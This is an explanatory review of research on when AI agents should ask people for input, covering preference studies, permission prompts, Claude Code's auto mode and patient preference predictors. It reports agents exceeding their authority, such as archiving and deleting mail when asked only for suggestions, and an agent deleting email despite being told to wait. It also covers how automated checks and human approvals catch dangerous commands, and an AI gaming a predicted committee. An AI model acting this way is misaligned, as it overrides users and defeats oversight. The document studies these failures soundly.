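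The researchers sort product features by what a shopper needs before she can form a view. A question is enough for some features, such as price, while others require examples and a third group requires an explanation. They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation.

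Nobody answered all ten questions directly. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures do not show that the preferences were firm or that people would have been happy with the sweater. The same feature was easy for some people and hard for others, so an agent cannot rely on a fixed list of easy questions.

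A larger test used simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. An agent could talk to the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the shopper then chose one. The right choice was an item that a real customer had bought or rated highly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew all the shopper's preferences from the start, the shopper chose the right item 94.3 percent of the time. When it had to help the shopper develop those preferences, this fell to 27.6 percent, and none of the five models tested exceeded 56 percent in any category.

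GPT-5.2's results show how asking can fail. It scored 57.0 percent when questions alone could bring out every preference, but only 27.7 percent when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When one shopper wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 1980s with a strong adult female lead, the model spent turn after turn asking how strict each requirement was instead of looking for films that fitted.

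When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with ones that listed every feature, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent, because the shoppers learned about features they had not thought of.

Ruth may have no view about arriving late at a wedding until her agent shows her a train that would get her from the conference to the dinner by eight. Asking whether she prefers family or work would never have led her to form one. But helping someone form a preference also gives the agent a chance to shape it, and the shopping test cannot detect this. Its simulated shoppers always form the preference that matches the item the real customer chose, so an agent could not persuade them to want something else.

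### Showing people the choices an agent made

An agent can also finish the task first and then show which choices it made. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who has an agent find the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds a price that is correct on that assumption. The teacher has no reason to question the price until the class arrives and owes a surcharge.

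Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether showing people alternative analyses would help them catch such assumptions. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and gave them two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. Experts had already found several defensible ways to analyse each set of data, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side. Participants recorded their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

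People who saw only the extreme result moved much closer to it than people who also saw alternatives. On a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it completely), showing alternatives reduced the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28, a large effect (−0.63 in standardised terms). People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

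Reviewing the alternatives took people about 138 seconds longer, and they found it more demanding. Ruth could answer four half-minute questions in less time than that, so reviewing choices afterwards isn't worth the time if one short question would have settled the matter. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little. The experiment also probably overstates the benefit for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose the most extreme result for people who saw only one, and a typical result would have misled them less.

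Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a way to show people an agent's choices while it is still working. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, they describe Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the main agent has made without asking, suggests other directions and lets the user chat about the task. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web tools, once with the panel and once without.

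| Median rating out of 7 | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people discovered an unwanted decision in time to change it. Others found the panel tiring, especially when it raised matters several steps ahead. It asked one designer about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, when she would rather have heard about spacing and fonts. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people deferred less to the agent, so only the Washington study provides evidence of that. The panel also combined several features, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from listing the agent's decisions.

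The information an agent shows people affects how well they judge it. In the fact-checking study where people took over the AI's least confident cases, Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters an AI assistant. It made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

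This suggests that Ruth's agent should show her the invitation and the conference programme before telling her what it would do. The parallel with checking facts is loose, though. Good evidence can settle whether a sentence is true, which lets researchers check whether the AI was right to be confident, but nobody has an independent record of what Ruth values. Passing her the cases where her agent has low confidence might therefore work less well than it did with facts.

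### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can make decisions that the user never handed over. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes a list, but it also archives some threads and deletes some messages. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

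The researchers, mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In each task, the agent could do the job properly but was also technically able to overstep. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the combination.

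| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% against 21.6% |
| High or low reasoning effort | 19.1% against 19.3% |
| Ordinary pressure or a malicious instruction | 23.5% against 17.6% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm, or would not | 17.9% against 20.8% |

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so their results don't justify their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The comparisons are more informative. More reasoning did not keep agents within their instructions, and ordinary pressures led them to overstep more often than planted commands did. For Ruth's agent, an ordinary pressure might be a request in the invitation to reply by tonight.

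Agents asked the user a question before finishing in about a third of runs, and they overstepped their authority less often in those runs. This link held after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject of the task. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask or stay silent. Agents may have asked most often when the limits of their authority were easy to see, in which case they might have behaved well anyway.

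Even if asking accounts for the whole difference, asking in every run would have lowered the overall violation rate only from 19.2 to 14.0 percent. An agent can ask about one thing and exceed its authority on another. Asking was also unusually effective in this test because the simulated user was programmed to refuse any proposal that exceeded the agent's authority. A real user might approve some of those proposals.

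### Users, stakes and time

Most of the benchmarks replace the user with a program that answers at once, usually gives the right information, and has no other work to return to. The shared-attention model penalizes each interruption, but in the authority tests, answering a tenth question doesn't burden the simulated user. The tests may therefore make frequent asking look better than it would in practice. They may also make it look worse in some ways, because a real person can often guess what the agent needs from a clumsy question and give a more useful answer.

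The studies with real people have the opposite weakness. Participants were present and attentive but had little to lose, because they didn't have to live with the results, such as a wrong belief about monkeys or a dull restaurant video. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had limited motivation to get the task right. Five of the sixteen also said novelty was one reason for their interest in the panel, so someone who sees it every day might soon stop reading it.

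The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they were short, while the dispute is about what an agent should do after a long run of correct guesses. The sessions with the side panel and the statistical analyses each lasted about an hour, and agents in the authority tests had five minutes per task. None of the experiments followed an agent as it earned a user's trust and took on more of the user's affairs. A direct test would let some agents stop asking after months of good predictions, keep others asking, and compare how often users later objected to what the agents had done.

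## Usage records, surveys and developers' rules for deployed agents

Companies that run agents already have some of the data such a trial would produce, because they can see what people do after hundreds of sessions with the same agent. Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Until August 2026, users normally had to approve each action Claude Code took, such as running a command or changing a file, but they could turn off the approval prompts.

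### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run with all its actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also stepped in more often. People who had used the agent about 10 times interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

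Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Ruth would make the same change if she stopped reading every draft and instead monitored the agent's work, interrupting it when something looked wrong. Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, and the original settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. The people who reached 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

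Software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because a programmer can run the code, see whether it works and undo the change if it doesn't. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sending Ruth's letter to her cousin is also irreversible, so supervision that suits reversible actions may not suit it.

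The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
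| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The choices and clarifications make up 48 percent and are at least partly about what the user wants, so a better model of the user might make some of them unnecessary. Another 33 percent are requests for test results or access, which Claude would still need however well it knew the user's preferences. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude evidently also fails to ask some useful ones, because 32 percent of people's interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Only 5 percent changed the requirements partway through.

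Some of the data supports the view that agents can safely ask less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures show that people can intervene less without results getting worse, at least while the agent is improving. Intervening less may not have caused the higher success rate, since better models could explain both changes.

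### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and small-team users would no longer approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual approval prompts return.

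One reason Anthropic gives is that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of commands.

A trial with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the automated check on the same commands. The table gives the full comparison, based on the published totals.

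| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have caught 89.6 percent, so the reviewers added almost nothing to the check. The reviewers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

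The testers had less reason to be careful than real users, since they were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if they approved a bad command. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. The comparison also leaves out how often the check blocks harmless commands. Anthropic had a product decision to justify. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use agents, criticises research on oversight for using mostly artificial checking tasks, and the same criticism applies to this trial.

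Records of real use point in the same direction, though. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, an AI model graded the harm.

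All this evidence is about whether people notice danger, which is different from whether they know what they want. Wiping a database is bad for nearly everyone, so the right answer was the same for every tester, and an automated check can learn it from other people's cases. Whether to decline a wedding invitation depends on the person. The check might hold Ruth's letter because she can't unsend it, but it would be no better than her agent at predicting whether she wanted to go.

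Another figure in the announcement more closely reflects users' preferences. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and some users who reject a plan may only want a small revision. Even so, people do read plans, although they give little scrutiny to prompts that arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. Ruth might therefore pay more attention to one weekly list of proposed replies than to forty separate drafts.

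By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". Users could instead run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little damage, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed two members of the Claude Code team, reports that they said almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode.

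So when prompts weren't reduced, the result was often no review at all. This is a strong argument against asking for approval of every routine step, but a much weaker one against asking Ruth about her family, which might take one question a month. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which extends the method beyond coding to work closer to what Ruth's agent does.

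### Agents that wait for people

An agent that consults a person has to wait for the answer. Anthropic's staff took on more agents, and by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in Fortune, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

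If the agents had never waited, the same sessions would have taken a fifth of the time. But a company probably couldn't eliminate all the waiting by having agents ask fewer questions, because agents also wait when they have finished a job and need a new one, or when their user is away.

Leaving an agent waiting also matters less than it might seem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post on the study, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. If Ruth's cousin doesn't need an answer until Friday, Ruth's agent can wait until Thursday without inconveniencing her. Ruth's time is scarcer than the agent's, as in the mathematical models where several agents share one person.

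Wilmers and colleagues also emphasise attention, calculating that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff responded with "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as building tools to show what agents are doing and monitoring the systems in which they run. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of interactive sessions spent on this work rose from 10 to 22 percent. Non-technical employees also have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings.

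Staff who were short of attention therefore used some of it to decide what else to attend to. An agent that sorts other agents' questions could do this for Ruth, but it would need to know which questions she considers important. If it filed the wedding question under social events, she might never see it.

Output rose over the same period, as Anthropic wrote more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools. These figures measure quantity, not how often an agent did something its user would have decided differently. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, where one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Most households don't face that pressure and have nobody to build monitoring tools.

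### Whether checking agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. They start from what Bainbridge (1983) called an "irony of automation". The more a system can do without its operator, the less practice the operator gets and the less she knows about the situation when she has to take over.

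On their account, agents make this worse in several ways. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. She gets used to clicking "approve", and people find it hard to switch from quick, habitual judgements to careful ones mid-task. Experienced programmers resort to shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They then get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and become worse at both.

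Mitchell and colleagues add that if people approve poor work because they are tired or out of practice, future models that learn from their feedback may treat such work as acceptable. Training on ratings from users who cannot see what went wrong carries the same kind of risk, although in this case the users could have checked the work.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older automated systems, chatbots and writing tasks. They describe some of it as preliminary, including a study that linked writing essays with AI to reduced brain connectivity. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that some engineers at the company worry about losing their skills, based on a survey of 132 staff and 53 interviews, but their worry doesn't show that they have lost any. The approval trial did measure a drop, from 17 to 5 percent, but it happened within a single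 session, so it is more likely to reflect tiredness or boredom, which a break might cure, than a lasting decline.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to preferences. A programmer who stops writing code may forget how to spot a bug, but Ruth is unlikely to forget how to care about her cousin. She could, however, lose track of the facts. If her agent has answered her routine mail for a year, she may not know that her aunt has been ill and that the whole family hopes to meet at the wedding. Her answer would then be a poor guide to what she would want if she knew, even though nothing was wrong with her values.

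This problem does not by itself favour more questions or fewer, because frequent prompts tire people and long silences leave them uninformed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in moments that make users stop and think, and displays that help them catch up on what the agent has done. They also want organisations to train staff to recognise fatigue, to rotate them through supervision and to keep their skills in use. Ruth could do something similar by reading her own family mail once a month, without her agent's summary.

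### What people say they want

Usage records show what people put up with, which may differ from what they would choose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults on how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person answered about one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 answers.

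| How much the AI should do | All tasks | Communication | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | – | 31.8% |
| A little | 17.7% | – | – |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% | – | – |
| A lot | 25.8% | – | – |
| The entire amount | 15.0% | 25.3% | 10.0% |

The dashes mark figures that the researchers do not give in their text. About 69 percent of answers fell between wanting to do everything oneself and wanting to hand over the whole task. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate emotional support.

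People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. This was the strongest link the researchers found, and it held after they accounted for the area of life and people's experience with AI. A task's effect on the well-being of people the participants cared about made no clear difference to how much they wanted the AI to do, once the researchers accounted for other factors. Ruth may hand over family letters to her agent because it has been good with bills. Trust can also be misplaced. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people trusted flattering AI models more than less flattering ones.

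Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to find possible appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final decision. In 8.8 percent of the usable answers, people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, which is only modest support for that conclusion. However, because the question was about how the AI should work, people may have assumed they could say no.

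A study of in-car assistants asked about approval more directly. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, had 126 people, mostly in Germany, choose how independently a car should perform 14 functions. They could pick one or more of five levels:

- 0: the driver does it without help;
- 1: the car makes a suggestion and the driver does it;
- 2: the car does it after the driver approves;
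- 3: the car does it unless the driver objects;
- 4: the car simply does it.

| Function | Average level |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adjust the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Control the navigation | 1.72 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Start a phone call | 1.25 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

Most of the averages fell between the system suggesting an action and acting with approval. People wanted more say over a text message than over overtaking, even though overtaking can cause a crash. In general, they preferred less autonomy for functions they thought carried physical risk, a threat to privacy or social risk, as a letter to Ruth's cousin does.

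The two surveys seem to conflict on messages, since the American respondents were relatively keen to delegate communication. This may be because "communication" covers more than sending a text, or because the surveys sampled different kinds of people. Most of the Americans had a positive view of AI, and 88 percent considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Both surveys were also about imagined situations, so respondents without such experience may have underestimated how much they would mind an agent sending an embarrassing message, or having to approve forty messages a day.

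The car study better explains why a general rule would fit people badly. Zepf and colleagues found that 20 percent of the variation in people's choices came from differences between functions, and another 20 percent came from some people wanting more autonomy overall than others. The remaining 60 percent came from individuals' views about particular functions and from random noise, and the study couldn't separate the two. Their statistical models could roughly rank new functions by how much autonomy people would accept, but they predicted individual people's choices poorly.

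Ruth's agent could therefore guess that people generally want more say over letters than over lighting, but it would have to learn from her whether she wants to see letters to cousins. Asking her once could settle that for a long time.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers have to set a default for users who never express such a preference. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and in its study of agent autonomy it encourages other companies to do the same. It considers the ability to recognise uncertainty a safety measure that complements permission systems. It also advises governments not to require people to approve every action, because it thinks this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

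In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, Anthropic says that Claude should look for ways to keep working on long tasks, because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. For instance, Claude could ask a question and carry on in the meantime, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it should take special care before a potentially destructive action. Mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

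This resembles the off-switch game, in which asking is worth more when a mistake would be worse. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which is a reason to ask even when Claude is sure what they want. Under the constitution, Claude judges how these considerations apply in each case.

Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, has relied more on limits agreed in advance. An agent should work within a scope of autonomy that covers which subgoals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for clarification or approval. Ruth could require the agent to stop and check with her about letters to relatives, but only if she thought of this before the invitation arrived.

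If she didn't, both companies' rules would leave the decision largely to the agent. A polite refusal doesn't look destructive, and an agent that counts weddings as leisure wouldn't see it as ambiguous.

An explicit instruction may not be enough either. In February 2026, an agent deleted a researcher's email after the researcher had told it to wait for approval. An instruction works only if the model follows it. A permission prompt is more dependable because the software around the model blocks the action until someone answers. In Claude Code's auto mode, most of users' permission rules still apply before the automated check evaluates an action. Anthropic also has some prohibitions that the check should never waive, such as a ban on sending a user's secrets to an outside service.

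Ruth would be safer with a rule in her mail software that holds every message to a relative than with a sentence in her agent's instructions. Carey's advice to keep a shutdown mechanism small and simple applies here too. But the software would need a list of her relatives, and the rule would also stop the agent from thanking an uncle for a birthday card.

Her rule might also fail to reach the agent that does the work. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) describe how a user's agent may pass a trip request to a travel company's agent, which then deals with a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only the first agent. They focus mainly on personal data, and propose building people's preferences into the standard protocols that agents use to communicate, so that each agent in the chain receives them. Those protocols would also have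 to carry Ruth's request to be asked before an agent books anything non-refundable.

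## Whether accurate prediction could replace asking

Suppose Ruth's agent could correctly predict her answer to any question, on any day and in any wording. She would not need rules about letters to relatives. The agent would know tonight whether she would choose the wedding or the conference, and it is not obvious why it should still ask her.

### Whether people are right by definition

One possible reason to keep asking is that people are right about their own values by definition, as Bridgers and colleagues claimed in their 2024 post. Charlie Steiner disputed this in the comments, calling it a convenient assumption for easy questions that breaks down on hard ones, because people answer differently in different settings and somebody has to interpret the answers before acting on them. People can also disagree with themselves. Ruth might say that she would rather give the talk, then admit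 that she was tired and that her agent is probably a better judge. She can't be right by definition both times, because her second statement implies that she was probably wrong about the talk.

Steiner also expects AI to become good at predicting what people will do in unfamiliar situations. That would help if moral questions could be reduced, in a philosophically satisfying way, to questions about human behaviour. But it would also mean that people could not rely on an AI's ignorance to keep it open to correction, a problem known as fully updated deference.

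In the reply where she recast humans as the source of information about their values, Sophie Bridgers added that people could supply this information under better conditions than a quick survey. For example, carefully chosen people might debate a set of questions, and an AI could draft a constitution for itself from their answers. Their objections would reveal values missing from the draft, and the AI could point out where those objections contradicted their earlier statements.

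Steiner thought that trying to make people more accurate in this way was doomed. People's conclusions depend on arbitrary things, such as what they happen to have read, and some may see their snap judgements as an important part of being human. Steiner would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. A committee of reviewers is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict on a proposal and treat the prediction as feedback, and the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate.

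Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Some people would have to check it, although she agreed that they could do less once it had passed. To be 95 percent confident that the predictor's error rate is below 1 percent, Ruth would need to check about 300 predictions and find no mistakes, because a predictor that is wrong 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 in a row right. If her agent faces one family question a month, that would take 25 years. She could check its restaurant bookings much faster, but she would learn little from them about its accuracy on family questions.

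Steiner also argued that a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than a predicted one. This is partly right, because an agent cannot rig an answer that its actions don't affect. But in Steiner's scheme the AI still writes the proposal, so it could privately try thousands of wordings on the predicted committee until one succeeded. Real people would notice if it kept returning with new wordings.

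Most of Bridgers's reply concerns how to verify an AI that might be wrong, might drift as values change, or might understand people perfectly and still deceive them. If we assume that the AI is accurate and honest, those reasons to keep asking people disappear. Her remaining worry is "AI paternalism", her term for assuming that the AI knows best and ignoring people who disagree with it.

### Mill on knowledge and the right to decide

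In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill writes that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Others must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular case. Mill concludes that when society interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly. This is an argument about knowledge, though it is easy to confuse with an argument about who should decide.

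This is a good argument against an agent that knows only Ruth's age and income. It is weaker against one that has read all her mail, and it no longer applies if the agent predicts her perfectly.

Mill's other arguments apply no matter who knows more. He holds that if a person has reasonable sense and experience, his own plan for his life is the best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. He calls each person "the final judge" of his own concerns, and thinks that the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others force them to do what those others think is good for them. On this view, the decision belongs to Ruth even if she is about to get it wrong.

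He also thinks people develop judgement by choosing, much as they develop muscles by using them. He concedes that someone could be guided along a good path without ever choosing, but thinks they would be a lesser human being for it. An agent that answered every invitation exactly as Ruth would have done might leave her out of practice at working out what she owes her family. This is a reason for her to make some decisions herself, particularly difficult ones, but she would gain little from trivial choices such as which notepaper to use.

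Mill lets people act on a prediction in some cases. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. By assumption, Ruth's agent is as sure of her wishes as the bystander is of the man's. But her cousin can wait until Friday, so the agent has time to ask her.

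Mill was writing about coercion, however, and Ruth chose to employ her agent. If she has told it to handle her invitations, it restricts her freedom no more than a secretary would. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would give up all his future freedom. Ruth can delegate a great deal without giving up her right to decide, as long as she can still overrule the agent or dismiss it.

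### Predicting what unconscious patients want

Doctors regularly treat people who cannot be asked what they want. In many countries, a relative or other representative then tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

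Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid for such cases in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. A model would use the correlations to estimate what a patient with S's characteristics would probably choose. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate. It could inform the discussion, determine the treatment unless the representative objected, or determine the treatment unless there were compelling reasons to think the estimate conflicted with the patient's values.

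*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78.9 percent of 1,169 people surveyed would want an AI to predict their treatment preferences if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2 percent would not. But critics objected that even an accurate prediction would rest on the wrong kind of evidence. If most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, we have learned about other women but not about her reasons. Patients may also care how others work out their wishes, and some would hate to be reduced to their demographics.

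Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version to meet these objections. They would further train a language model on S's own emails, posts, medical records and any questionnaires she had answered while well. The model might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue. They could also use it to estimate how much she would want her family involved and how sure she was of her own preferences. People could decide in advance whether to allow such a model and which data it could use.

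Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary if the patient's messages contain her views on the decision, because her family and doctors would do better to read them. If the messages don't contain her views, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, perhaps in a convincing imitation of her voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that quotes what the patient wrote, and compares it with a P4 using an imaginary patient, Alice, who is paralysed and unconscious after a car crash.

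| What Alice's messages contain | Personalised predictor | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| A clear recent statement to a close friend | Repeats her view without the context | Shows the message, its date and its source |
| Nothing relevant | Makes a plausible guess | Finds little or nothing |
| Years of statements in line with her church, then private doubts | Favours the older view because it is more frequent | Shows both and leaves the family to weigh them |

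Much of the evidence about a person's preferences is indirect, but the dilemma assumes that evidence is either present or absent. Even if Ruth never wrote about weddings, hundreds of small remarks about her relatives could together suggest what she would want, and a list of quotations would not combine them into a prediction. In practice, models seem to gain little from such indirect evidence, as Ahn and colleagues found, which supports Marchegiani's view. The search tool might also show Alice's family private messages that she never meant them to see.

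Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defended the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so they do not answer the dilemma directly. They regard the model's tendency to fall back on other people's views as a technical problem that better training might solve. They also suggest that the model could justify a prediction by citing evidence for the family to assess, such as an old email to someone whose father had had a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. This would bring the predictor closer to Marchegiani's search tool, provided the email existed and had actually influenced the prediction.

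They mainly argue that critics should compare the predictor with what happens now. Relatives are often wrong, some patients have no relatives, and decades of encouraging people to write instructions have had limited success. An early prototype built by other researchers, using a different kind of machine learning, reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 percent, at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. Earp and colleagues hope that a model based on interviews could reach about 85 percent. But that figure is Park and colleagues' adjusted score, which is well above the share of answers their twins actually matched.

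They also acknowledge that nobody can fully check a prediction about someone who cannot answer. The best available test is to ask healthy people what treatment they would want for hypothetical illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions, so even a tool for patients who can't be asked depends on asking other people.

### Why doctors would still ask a patient who is awake

Earp and colleagues intended their predictor only for cases where nobody can determine the patient's wishes directly, and Marchegiani still considers written instructions the best guide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual principle that doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults who are able to decide. The participants disagree about nearly everything else, but none proposes that doctors consult a model instead of asking a competent, conscious patient.

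Funer and Hempeler set out the accepted order of priority, which has a rough parallel in Ruth's case.

| What is available | What should guide treatment | Parallel for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| The patient can decide now | Her decision | She answers tonight |
| She gave instructions earlier | Those instructions | She has set a rule for family invitations |
| Others know her values or past choices | What she would probably have chosen | Her agent predicts from its records |
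| Nobody knows what she valued | Her best interests, as a reasonable person would see them | Her agent does what would suit most people |

They give two reasons for ranking instructions above predictions. The first is accuracy, because an instruction is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, while a prediction is an inference. The second is authority. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that written instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a patient who gives one makes a decision as well as revealing what she wants. Even a perfect forgery of Ruth's signature would not mean that she had agreed to anything.

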